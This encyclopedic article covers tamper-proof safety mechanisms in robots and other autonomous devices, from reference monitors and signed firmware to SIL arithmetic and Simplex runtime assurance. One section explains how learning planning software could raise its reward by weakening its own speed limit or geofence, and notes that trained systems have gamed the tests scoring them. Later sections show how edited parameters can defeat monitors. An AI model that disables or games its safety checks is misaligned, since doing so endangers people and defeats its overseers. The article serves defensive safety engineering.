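# Tamper-Proof Safety Mechanisms in Autonomous Devices

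## Safety checks, controllers and the meaning of tamper-proof

A safety mechanism, or safety check, is a part of an autonomous machine that prevents or stops harmful action regardless of what the rest of the machine commands. Robots, drones, driverless vehicles and automated factory equipment all have such checks, which range from speed limits to buttons that cut the power. A check is tamper-proof if neither the machine's own software nor anyone else who might want to alter, disable or bypass it can do so. Anyone who argues that a machine is safe because of its checks relies on this condition, since a speed limit that has been rewritten may no longer protect people.

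Tamper-proof safety mechanisms draw on safety engineering, which has mostly dealt with equipment failures, and security engineering, which has mostly dealt with intruders. The two fields have separate histories. Much of the vocabulary of tamper-proofing comes from security, particularly military computing in the 1970s and the hardware that banks use.

### One command through a delivery robot

For example, a small wheeled robot might carry groceries along a pavement. Its cameras, laser rangefinder (lidar) and satellite receiver send measurements to the main controller, the hardware and software that determine what the robot does in normal operation. The main controller is the most complicated part of the machine, and engineers often train parts of it on data instead of writing them by hand. It estimates where the robot is and what is around it, plans a path, and issues a command, such as to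 drive forward at 2 metres per second. A safety check then compares the command with a rule before it reaches the wheels. If the rule caps speed on pavements at 1.5 metres per second, the check either lowers the speed to 1.5 or orders a stop, and the motor electronics turn the result into current.

A check like this typically runs on a microcontroller, a cheap single chip that combines a processor, a little memory and the circuits for reading sensors and switching motors. The chip keeps its software, called firmware, in memory that survives a loss of power. One robot may contain a dozen microcontrollers, in parts such as the battery, brakes and wheels. Manufacturers want to be able to replace the firmware in each of them to fix mistakes. This accounts for much of the difficulty of preventing tampering, because anyone who can pass for the manufacturer can replace the firmware too.

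*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that learn, divides a robot into four layers. The bottom layer, which the survey calls the last line of defence against physical harm, consists of the sensors, motors and power supply. Above it are the operating system and internal communications, then the software that perceives and plans, and at the top the remote servers that store fleet data and send out updates. A check near the bottom can catch a bad command from any layer above it, but each of those layers is also a possible route for tampering with the check.

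The simplest check is a limit, which compares one number, such as speed, gripping force or motor temperature, with a stored bound. A geofence is a limit on position. It compares the robot's location with a stored boundary and blocks commands that would carry the robot across. It relies on receiving an accurate location, so a forged satellite signal can defeat it even if nobody has altered its code. A watchdog timer guards against software that freezes. It counts down to zero, and the main software has to reset it every fraction of a second. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and the timer circuit restarts the processor or cuts power to the motors.

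An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine, and in the sturdiest versions the button breaks the motor circuit directly, with no software in between. Stopping is not always safe, though. It suits the delivery robot on a pavement but not on a railway crossing, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. Engineers therefore speak of a safe state, meaning a condition in which the device poses acceptable risk, and reaching one may take some more driving or flying. A backup controller does that job: it is simpler than the main controller, engineers have verified it more thoroughly, and it takes over when a monitor finds the main controller's commands unsafe. (The arrangement goes by the name of runtime assurance.)

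Each of these checks has a part that a person or a program could change, such as the stored bound, the map, the timer's setting, the wire behind the button, or the switch that selects between two controllers.

### Accidents and deliberate acts

Engineers traditionally separate safety from security by cause. In Feng and colleagues' definition, safety concerns random faults and unintended interactions, while security concerns deliberate hostile acts. They add that the consequences in robots are often similar. A hostile laser pulse and a stray reflection can produce the same lidar error, and either could cause the robot to hit a pedestrian.

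Random failures and attacks still call for different defences. Two brake sensors protect against random failure because they rarely both fail in the same hour, but an attacker who knows how to fool one can fool both at once. Similarly, the watchdog timer detects frozen software, which stops resetting the counter, but not malicious software that keeps resetting it on time while steering the robot into traffic.

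Computer designers met this problem half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which James P. Anderson and a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force, observed that the controls in commercial computers existed to contain accidents and errors, and that their designers had dismissed the idea that a customer would deliberately try to seize the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explained that an operating system is not necessarily secure just because it has to protect its users from one another's faulty programs. The systems of the day gave limited protection against accidental violations and almost none against deliberate ones.

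Adequate protection depends on who the attacker is. A threat model states who may tamper, and with what access, skill and budget. For the delivery robot, the candidates include a thief with a screwdriver, an owner who wants faster deliveries, a repair technician, and an intruder on the network. The robot's main controller is another, since an intruder may have taken it over, or it may send a command that disables a check simply because its training never ruled that out. Anderson was concerned above all with a comparable insider, the "malicious user" who already has legitimate access to the computer and can run programs on it. Barriers around the machine do not protect against such a user.

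### Tamper-proof and its more modest relatives

In the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011), Smith writes that marketers like the word "tamper-proof", while the engineers who build the devices regard it as an aspiration. Engineers prefer to talk about techniques, which Smith sorts into tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. Weingart's survey *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) explains most of these by comparison with burglary.

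A tamper-resistant device, like a bank vault, makes an attack slow and expensive. Cash machines use thick steel for this purpose, and circuits can be protected by a hard coating over the chip. Resistance becomes less effective as attackers improve, and Weingart mentions thieves who had begun to drag whole cash machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. If a device relies only on resistance, a careful intruder can also put everything back so that the owner never notices the attack.

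Tamper-evident devices show visible damage after someone interferes with them. For example, a seal tears, or white paint bleeds red where a blade has scratched it. This evidence does not prevent tampering, and as Weingart points out, it is useless unless someone is responsible for checking it. Delayed detection matters more for a robot than for a filing cabinet, because if a technician inspects the seals every Friday, a robot whose speed limit was altered on Monday could drive among pedestrians for days before anyone notices.

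Tamper-responsive devices detect an intrusion and act on it. If no guard is near enough to respond, the device usually erases the secrets inside it. This works when data is the only valuable thing in the device. A robot may be moving when it detects tampering, so it also has to bring itself to a safe state.

Designers combine these techniques. In Weingart's example of an attack that takes days, a tamper-resistant layer slows the intruder down, and regular inspection of a tamper-evident layer over it reveals the damage before the attack is complete. He also insists that any judgement that a device is secure enough goes out of date, so evaluators have to repeat it. "Tamper-proof" is therefore best read as a claim relative to a threat model. A check may be tamper-proof against anyone who sends the robot messages over the network but not against someone with a drill and a few hours. For Anderson,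 a protective mechanism lost its integrity whether someone altered it by hand or by program.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson proposed controlling their access with a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the idea and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that carry it out. He required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

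A robot's safety check has a similar place between the main controller and the motors. The likeness has a limit. Anderson's mechanism looked up a permission, whereas a robot's check has to judge whether a particular speed is acceptable at this spot and this moment, which means it depends on measurements as well as on a list. But the three requirements concern the integrity of the mechanism and not the content of its rule, so they carry over. Robots can violate each of them in familiar ways:

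- Tamper-proof: the speed limit sits in a settings file that the main controller can overwrite.
- Always invoked: the check examines commands from the route planner but not those from the joystick that staff use to drive the robot remotely.
- Small enough to verify: the check is a few routines scattered through a million lines of navigation software.

Designers easily miss a consequence that Anderson drew from the requirement of constant invocation. If the mechanism exempts some group of programs from its checks, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. The remote-driving software in the example has in effect become part of the safety check, so somebody has to verify it too.

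The other two requirements depend on the check being small. A check is tamper-proof if no program can ever change it, and always invoked if no command can reach the motors by another path. Both are claims that something does not exist, which ordinary testing is poor at establishing. Anderson's example was "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into computers on their owners' behalf. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves the state of the system unknown (Anderson knew of no team that had yet failed). To show that no flaw remains, someone has to examine every case, which is possible only when there are few enough of them. Extra code also adds risk directly, since each added routine may contain a mistake that lets an attacker reach the check.

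One of Anderson's examples shows how hard it is to meet all the requirements together. The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer, had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Its operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that confinement suspended, even when doing work for a user, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

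The limit on what counts as small has risen since. In 2009 researchers published a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code of seL4, a compact operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The three requirements have hardly changed. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the requirement for a reference monitor from the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The wording is almost Anderson's, but the requirement is in none of the catalogue's baselines, the sets of controls that NIST recommends as a starting point. SPARTA's *AC-25*, part of a security catalogue for space systems, rewrites it as a sample requirement for a spacecraft.

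Anderson limited the concept by assuming that the computer identified its users reliably, that guards and locks protected the hardware, that communication lines were secure and that the components worked. A mainframe in an Air Force building could meet those assumptions, but a delivery robot spends its day on a public pavement, where anyone can pick it up.

### What the check itself depends on

The trusted computing base of a safety check is all the hardware, software and data that must be right for the check to work. "Trusted" means that the designers must rely on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. For the robot's speed limit, the base includes the code that makes the comparison, the stored limit, the chip, the sensor that measures wheel speed, the connection to the motors, and any program that could overwrite the code or the limit. Even fifty lines of excellent checking code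 have a large base if they share memory with a large operating system that can modify them.

One component can verify the next, but no earlier component can catch a mistake in the first. That first component is called the root of trust. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In a microcontroller, it is often a short program that the manufacturer stores in permanent memory at the factory, along with a key for verifying whatever runs next.

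Verification of this kind relies on two cryptographic tools. The first, a cryptographic hash function, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, called a fingerprint here. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* lists two properties that the function must have. It must be one-way, which means that nobody can feasibly find data that produces a given fingerprint, and collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. For an ideal 256-bit function, the best general method of finding a collision takes around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. For practical purposes, altered firmware therefore has a different fingerprint from the original. However, comparing fingerprints doesn't protect the robot if an attacker can replace both the firmware and the stored fingerprint.

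Digital signatures close that gap by using two mathematically linked keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in every robot. To release new firmware, the manufacturer computes its hash, uses the private key to produce a signature from that hash, and sends the signature with the firmware. The robot computes the hash of the firmware it receives and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. Anyone can perform this check, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes it. Signatures therefore reveal unauthorised changes and authenticate the signer, the two purposes named in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. They do not show that the firmware works correctly, because a manufacturer can sign faulty firmware. The public key need not be secret, but it must be protected against replacement, because an attacker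 who replaces it with his own can sign any firmware he likes. Designers therefore tend to place it in the root of trust.

All this assumes that certain calculations are too hard to carry out, but mathematicians sometimes find a shortcut. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Those standards include signature methods that NIST published in August 2024. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days before the statement, the US National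 Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the change to post-quantum methods and to build in "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another. A robot whose manufacturer has fixed the verification method in permanent memory needs new hardware to replace it.

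## Why a safety guarantee depends on tamper-proof checks

Safety engineers express the reliability of a check as a probability. They usually calculate it from how often parts break, assuming that the check will still be in place when it is needed. Simple arithmetic shows how much weaker a safety guarantee becomes if somebody may have switched the check off.

### Failure on demand

The delivery robot's speed check matters only when the main controller issues a command that would otherwise cause harm, which engineers call a demand on the check. The probability of failure on demand, *p*, is the probability that the check fails to act when a demand arrives. A robot that faces *d* demands a year therefore causes an average of *d* × *p* harmful events a year. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a guide from the factory-controls maker Omron, gives the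 required *p* as the tolerable rate of harmful events divided by the rate of demands. With 10 demands a year and *p* = 0.001, the robot causes an average of 0.01 harmful events a year, or one a century.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, grades checks by numbers of this kind. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand divides the standard's requirements into what a safety function must do and how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. The standard states this likelihood as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which Iddir, an engineer who specialises in quantifying risk, describes as order-of-magnitude bands of risk reduction. SIL 1 covers values of *p* from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from there to 0.001, and so on to SIL 4, which ends at 0.00001. These bands are for checks that face no more than one demand a year. For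 checks that face more frequent demands, such as the robot's, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead, but *p* is easier to follow and tampering affects both measures in the same way.

To estimate *p*, engineers need to know how often the parts break and how long a break goes unnoticed. Suppose the speed check fails silently once in 500 years of operation, and a technician tests it every year. On average, a failure happens halfway between two tests, so the check is out of action for half a year in every 500 years, which gives *p* = 0.001. The workshop slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) add corrections for imperfect tests and for common causes, which make several parts fail together.

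All of this concerns accidental faults. Feng and colleagues place IEC 61508 in a tradition concerned with random hardware failures and software mistakes, and *p* measures only the hardware failures. Deleting the speed limit from the robot's memory is neither kind of fault. It removes the check, but the engineer's calculation still gives 0.001.

### Adding the chance that the check is off

Let *q* be the probability that someone or something has disabled the check by the time a demand arrives. If the check is off, it fails for certain. If it is on, which has probability 1 − *q*, it fails with probability *p* as before. Adding the two cases gives

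effective failure probability = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

One can think of *q* as the share of time the check is disabled. If people tamper with one robot in ten each year, and each of those robots runs for about five weeks before anyone notices, *q* is roughly 0.01. The effective failure probability is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, so a check at the good end of SIL 2 performs like one in SIL 1. With 10 demands a year, the robot now causes 0.11 harmful events a year, or one every nine years.

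More reliable electronics cannot make up for tampering. Even if the check never broke, there would still be 0.10 harmful events a year, because *q* does not depend on *p*. For tampering to add no more harm than breakage does, *q* also has to be about 0.001, which allows the check to be disabled for just under nine hours a year. At the strict end of SIL 4, the limit is about five minutes a year.

The usual remedy for an unreliable check is a second one. A wall chart from the instrument maker PR electronics lists how many hardware faults a safety function must survive under one of the standard's routes: none at SIL 1, one at SIL 3 and two at SIL 4. If the robot gets a second speed check with its own chip and sensor, and the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. Full independence is rare, since a hot summer or a bad batch of capacitors can affect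 both chips. The part of the standard that gives worked methods (IEC, 2010) has an annex on estimating such common-cause hardware failures. If 5% of failures affect both checks, *p* is about 0.00005, which is fifty times the figure for full independence but a twentieth of the figure for a single check.

Up to 100% of failures caused by tampering can affect both checks at once. If two checks read their limit from the same settings file, or accept new firmware under the same key, a single act of tampering defeats both.

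| Arrangement | Failure probability per demand | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no tampering | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| One check, *q* = 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Two independent checks, no tampering | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Two checks, one act disables both, *q* = 0.01 | 0.010001 | 0.10 |
| Two checks, separate and unrelated acts, *q* = 0.01 for each | 0.00012 | 0.0012 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that tampering with one check doesn't make tampering with the other more likely. A person who disables one check and finds that the robot still slows down has a good reason to look for the other. Separate keys and wiring are worth having because they make the second check harder to disable, but they don't make the two acts of tampering independent.

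### When one person causes the danger and disables the check

Multiplying *d* by a failure probability is valid only if demands on the check arrive independently of whether it is working. That assumption is reasonable for breakage, since a failed capacitor doesn't make a child more likely to run into the robot's path. It need not hold when an intruder controls both the robot and its check, because the intruder can disable the check just when it is needed.

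Suppose an intruder disables the check for one minute a year. Then *q* is about 0.000002, and the formula predicts an extra 0.00002 harmful events a year, which most engineers would ignore. If the intruder uses that minute to drive the robot at full speed into a queue of people, the actual number is one extra event, about 50,000 times the prediction. The correct input to the formula is the probability that the check is off *given that a demand has arrived*. For this demand that probability is 1, however short the interruption, because the intruder creates the demand while the check is off.

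One fix is to count these attacks separately. If intruders attempt *a* such attacks on a robot each year, and each succeeds with probability *s*, the expected harm is *d*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*) + *as*. Component reliability does not affect the last term. No one can measure *a* on a test bench, because it depends on what people want and how they respond to defences. The calculation with *q* is therefore more useful for working out how rare tampering would have to be than for predicting accidents.

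Danger and tampering can also occur together when nobody intends harm. If an owner removes a robot's speed limit to finish deliveries sooner, the robot drives fast in the places where the limit used to intervene, so the same change increases the number of demands and disables the response to them. Feng and colleagues warn that engineers who assess cybersecurity and functional safety separately can miss risks that arise from interactions between software, sensors and motors. In this example, a safety team would have estimated *d* from robots that obey the limit, and a security team might have classified the owner's change as lost revenue.

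### One flaw in ten thousand robots

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 of these robots with identical firmware. At *p* = 0.001, about ten have a broken speed check at any moment, and which ten changes over time. A *q* of 0.01 might mean that about 100 owners have each altered a robot, or that there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 checks are off at once because one flaw or one stolen key opened every robot. The average is 100 disabled checks either way. But the fleet faces about 274 dangerous demands a day, which normally lead to a harmful event every three or four days. With every check off, they lead to 274 harmful events in a day, even if the attacker adds no dangerous demands.

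Random hardware failures rarely affect a whole fleet at once, but shared software flaws do, and an attacker can reach every robot through the manufacturer's update channels. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, a flaw that costs $500,000 to find and nothing to reuse costs the attacker $50 per robot. A designer judging whether anyone would spend that much on an attack therefore needs to consider the whole fleet as the target, rather than one grocery robot.

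Designers of nuclear weapons met a version of the problem in the 1960s. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, describe a code lock that the United States was developing for portable demolition charges. (Ross Anderson, of Cambridge University, is not the James P. Anderson of the Air Force study.) An engineer who exposed the lock during maintenance might learn the code, so the designers let only a small batch of warheads share one. Anderson and Kuhn similarly advise designing commercial systems so that an attacker who breaks into a moderate number of devices cannot ruin the whole system. They think public-key methods help somewhat, because they reduce the number of secrets that all the devices share. If a robot stores only the manufacturer's public key, a thief who dismantles it cannot use that key to sign firmware for the other 9,999. However, any mistake in the code that checks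 signatures would be present in all 10,000 robots.

### Who might tamper

Anderson and Kuhn use a classification from IBM engineers that ranks attackers by skill and money: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. They say the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Their example is the security module that banks use to process customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Banks accept this risk because they keep the modules in watched computer rooms and closely control the visits. A delivery robot isn't kept in a watched room, so its threat model has to start with who can reach the check and how.

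A remote intruder can try the same attack on thousands of robots from one place. Designers tend to define this threat too narrowly. Chowdhury, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and his co-authors argue that earlier systems for enforcing safety rules on home-automation apps relied on an unrealistic threat model. Besides the apps, unwanted commands can come from outside services whose code nobody can inspect, and people can operate the devices by hand. The joystick for driving the delivery robot remotely is a similar route for unwanted commands.

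The owner or operator has the robot in a garage all night, with tools and no witnesses. Owners seldom want anyone to be hurt, but they do want the robot to go faster, enter a closed street or keep moving when there are pigeons in the way. Pay-television companies learned early that their own customers could be opponents. Anderson and Kuhn describe subscribers who taped over one contact on a smartcard so that the company's signals could no longer cancel their channels. False alarms also lead people to disable checks. One family of smartcard chips had a circuit to detect a suspiciously slow clock, but it gave so many false alarms at power-up that the card's operating system stopped using it. Similarly, a designer who makes the robot's check more sensitive to lower *p* can raise *q*, since each needless stop gives the operator another reason to disable the check.

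Insiders and suppliers can tamper with the robot before it reaches its first customer. A programmer can weaken the limit in the source code, a chip supplier can leave a test connection open, and an employee with access to the private key can sign anything. Technicians are a harder case, because their access is legitimate. Anderson and Kuhn note that even on nuclear weapons, crews must disable the tamper protection for authorised maintenance, which they do with a separate unlock code. Anyone who can service a check can also turn it off, so the threat model has to include whoever holds the code.

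The robot's own adaptive software can also tamper with its safety checks, though this threat is less familiar. The software runs whenever the robot does, has legitimate access to much of the machine, and may try small variations of its behaviour millions of times. Suppose the planning software learns from experience and earns one point per delivery. It can manage 20 deliveries a day with the speed limit in force and 24 without it. Removing a constraint never lowers the best achievable score, and raises it whenever the constraint was preventing a higher one. If some available action weakens the limit and loses fewer than four points a day, the highest-scoring behaviour includes that action. This can happen even if the software has no hostile purpose and no information about what the limit is for. Designers can add a penalty for tampering, but a daily penalty of 40 points that takes effect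 one time in twenty subtracts only two points on average, so tampering still raises the score. Experimenters have repeatedly seen trained systems collect reward in ways their designers did not intend, sometimes by interfering with the tests that scored them.

This argument applies only if the software's actions can affect the limit. A controller that stopped learning at the factory and outputs only a steering angle and a speed cannot directly rewrite a settings file. Indirect effects are harder to rule out. A planner that still learns might learn to choose routes beside tall buildings, where satellite positioning is poor and the geofence often fails to trigger, simply because those routes scored well. Such software gains from weakening a check only in situations where the check would have intervened. So, as with the intruder who picks the moment, the check is most likely to be missing when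 it is needed.

Adaptive software can interfere with a check even when no reward is involved. *TinyAC* (2025) describes a small agent for sensor devices that monitors incoming data for spikes, dropouts and gaps. When it classifies a sensor as faulty, it disables the sensor at the operating-system level, and the application switches to a predefined fallback. This is a sensible way to keep bad data out of a model, but in a delivery robot, a distance sensor may well produce a spike when a person steps out from behind a van. Turning off the sensor would leave any check that relied on it without data. The same agent responds to a suspected theft by shutting down non-essential functions to save the battery. On a robot, choosing which functions are essential would be a safety decision, though the person making it might not realize this.

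### Devices that set their own policies

Some researchers want devices to have more of this freedom. In older management systems, an administrator writes rules in advance, each pairing an event and a condition with an action. Verma, Calo and colleagues point out in *Generative Policy model for Autonomic Management* that this requires the administrator to predict future conditions. They propose letting the managed system make more decisions about its own operation while keeping the requirements for consistency and compliance. Verma, Calo and Cirincione (2018) also warn in *Distributed AI and Security Issues in Federated Environments* that as devices learn and adapt on their own, they expose new kinds of vulnerability and give attackers more targets.

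Members of the group, who came from IBM, Purdue University and British and American defence research bodies, took up the extreme case at a computing conference in Vienna. *How to prevent Skynet from forming* (Calo, Verma and colleagues, 2018) is named after the military system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They treat the danger as a problem of device management, where intelligent systems manage themselves and set their own policies, and discuss mechanisms that could keep such systems from becoming malignant. Their abstract does not mention the possibility that a device might alter those mechanisms.

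How much protection a safety mechanism gives depends on whether it can be tampered with. If "never exceed 1.5 metres per second on a pavement" is one of hundreds of policies that a robot may revise, it binds the robot only until the next revision. The limit has to be stored where the revising software cannot write to it. *Generating Client Side Policies for Cyber-Physical Safety* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) proposes an architecture for internet-connected machines in which a system automatically generates the policies for its own protection. The policy generator then needs the same protection, as part of the trusted computing base, because an intruder who corrupts it can dictate those policies.

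Matei and Bertino (2018) suggest in *Can N-version Decision-Making Prevent the Rebirth of HAL 9000 in Military Camo?* that several AI systems should check one another, so that none pursues a mission at the expense of its human operators. This is another form of redundancy, so the same arithmetic applies as for the two speed checks. Five AI systems would be a strong safeguard if they failed independently, but they could all go wrong together if they learned from the same data, ran on the same computer or took updates from the same server.

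### The objection that nothing is tamper-proof

A safety guarantee that depends on a tamper-proof check is worthless if no such check exists. Anderson and Kuhn supply much of the evidence for this objection, though their own claim is narrower. They report that smartcards "are broken routinely". A senior official of a military agency who read their draft confirmed that nobody can keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

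Most of their attacks aimed to read secret keys, but an attacker does no harm by reading a robot's speed limit without changing it. Stolen keys can authorise changes, though, and some of the techniques they describe make a processor skip or garble an instruction, which would defeat a speed check as easily as a password check. They also left out circuit-board tampering, which may be the easiest route for a robot, since an owner can run a wire from the main controller straight to the motor electronics without opening a chip. So the objection is, if anything, more serious for robots than for smartcards.

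"Tamper-proof" only has meaning relative to a particular opponent and the cost of defeating the mechanism, so making tampering expensive and slow may be enough against that opponent. An owner who would earn an extra $1,000 a year from a faster robot will not pay $5,000 to remove the limit. Anderson and Kuhn describe a case with a much stronger opponent. Seismic sensors for verifying a nuclear test ban had to withstand a hostile government with unsupervised access. The builders put the instruments in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The seismometers could then detect most attempts to dig them out, and inspectors also arrived at random.

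This reply is sound, but it makes the guarantee depend on facts that can change. The first owner to defeat the check may have to pay $5,000, but once someone sells a ready-made tool for $50, the same robot is no longer tamper-proof against the same people. Cost also does little to deter an attacker who wants the harm itself, such as a state at war. Against that attacker, the designer may have to give up the claim that the robot is tamper-proof and limit what a captured robot can do, for instance with a weaker motor.

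A manufacturer can also identify the right attacker but underestimate what that attacker can do. A European signals agency regarded one processor in Anderson and Kuhn's study as the most secure on general sale, but Kuhn defeated it in a student laboratory in less than three months. He was a clever outsider, the lowest of the three ranks of attacker in IBM's classification. Anderson and Kuhn recommended hostile testing by people who want the device to fail. The nuclear weapons laboratories already had competitors attack their designs, but according to Anderson and Kuhn, banks in 1996 were averse to any hostile review of theirs.

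## Separating the safety check from the controller it supervises

A safety check that works only while the main controller works correctly gives little protection, because the main controller is usually the hardest part to verify and the easiest for intruders to reach. Control engineers remove this dependence with runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a simpler backup.

### The Simplex architecture

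The Simplex architecture is a well-known form of runtime assurance. Its inventors wanted to test new, complicated controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). Simplex has a main controller, called the complex controller, and a backup, called the safety controller. A decision module monitors the machine's state and selects which controller's commands go to the motors.

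*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses "runtime assurance" more broadly, to include filters that adjust a dangerous command slightly instead of replacing it. In one of its examples, the main controller is a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

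Engineers cannot verify a pilot, and a large neural network is not much easier to verify. Testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a machine with learned parts will behave only in ways its designers anticipated. With runtime assurance, engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and (usually) the backup, and they don't have to repeat the work when the main controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex for this reason.

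The guarantee assumes nothing about the main controller, so it still applies if an intruder rewrites that controller. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) relied on this in *S3A*, which used Simplex to defend against malicious software after the Stuxnet worm had reprogrammed industrial controllers. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the machine stays safe only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle.

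### When to hand over

A monitor that waits for a rule to be broken acts too late, because machines have momentum. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states, where a state includes both position and speed. The constraint set contains every state that obeys the rule now, and the safe set contains only those from which the backup can keep obeying it forever. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

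The safe set depends on the backup as well as on the surroundings, and better brakes make it larger. If *x* is the current state, *u* is the main controller's command and *F*(*x*, *u*) is the state that would follow, the switching condition is

apply *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in the safe set; otherwise apply the backup's command.

If the machine starts inside the safe set, it stays there, because any command that passes the test leads to another state in the set and, by definition, the backup's commands never take the machine out of it. So the backup can always keep the machine safe, no matter what the main controller does. The monitor has to test the predicted state rather than the current one, because a single bad command could otherwise carry the machine beyond recovery before the next test.

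Designers can calculate the safe set in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step. A precalculated set is quick to consult, but for complicated machines it is hard to compute and tends to be much smaller than necessary, so the backup intervenes too often. Simulation gives the main controller more freedom, but according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), proving safety at run time risks missing deadlines on embedded computers.

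*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup controller need not be verified. In this design, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's command and ends in a permanently safe state, such as a standstill by the roadside. The decision module checks the whole sequence and stores it if it passes. If a later proposal fails the check or takes too long to compute, the module carries out the stored sequence. The paper proves that the machine remains safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module is correct. In a simulation of the design, 15 F-16s crossed a circle without colliding, even though the neural networks steering them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

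This makes the design depend less on the backup and more on the decision module, which now needs an accurate model of the machine and somewhere to keep the stored sequence. An intruder who can edit that sequence after the check defeats the design without tampering with either controller.

### A stopping distance, and a changed number

Suppose a rover drives towards a wall, and its backup does nothing but brake. If the rover travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at a rate *a*, the distance it needs is

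*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², the device travels 0.4 m before the brakes act and another 1 m while they stop it. The monitor must therefore hand over at least 1.4 m from the wall.

The monitor gets the braking rate from a stored setting. If someone changes the setting from 2 to 8 m/s², the formula gives 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 m, so the monitor doesn't trigger braking until the rover is 0.65 m from the wall. The rover travels 0.4 m while reacting, which leaves 0.25 m for braking. Its brakes can still only slow it at 2 m/s², so it hits the wall at √(4 − 2 × 2 × 0.25), or about 1.7 m/s, even though the monitor's code is intact and ran as its designers verified it.

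Other settings can be exploited in the same way. For example, if the monitor calculates speed from the wheels' rotation rate and stored diameter, halving the stored diameter halves the calculated speed.

| Change to the stored settings | Monitor hands over at | Rover hits the wall at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 m | It stops in time |
| Reaction time 0 s instead of 0.2 s | 1.00 m | 1.3 m/s |
| Braking 8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | 0.65 m | 1.7 m/s |
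| Wheel diameter half the true value | 0.45 m | 1.9 m/s |

Parameters therefore need the same protection as code, but they are harder to protect because people have good reasons to change them. On a wet pavement the same rover might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 2.4 m to stop, and a technician who fits larger wheels has to update the diameter. A designer can limit the damage from tampering by fixing a permitted range in the verified code. If the monitor rejects any braking value above 2.5 m/s², an intruder who changes that setting can cause an impact at no more than about 0.9 m/s.

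### What an intruder in the main controller can still reach

Simplex specifies what each part does, but not where it runs. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) explains that in early versions, both controllers and the decision module shared one processor and operating system. That was adequate for bugs in the complex controller, but an intruder who takes over the operating system can rewrite the limit, stop the decision module or send commands directly to the motors. An intruder may not even need to alter anything. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones and considers denial-of-service attacks, in which malicious software uses up resources that the safety controller needs to run on time.

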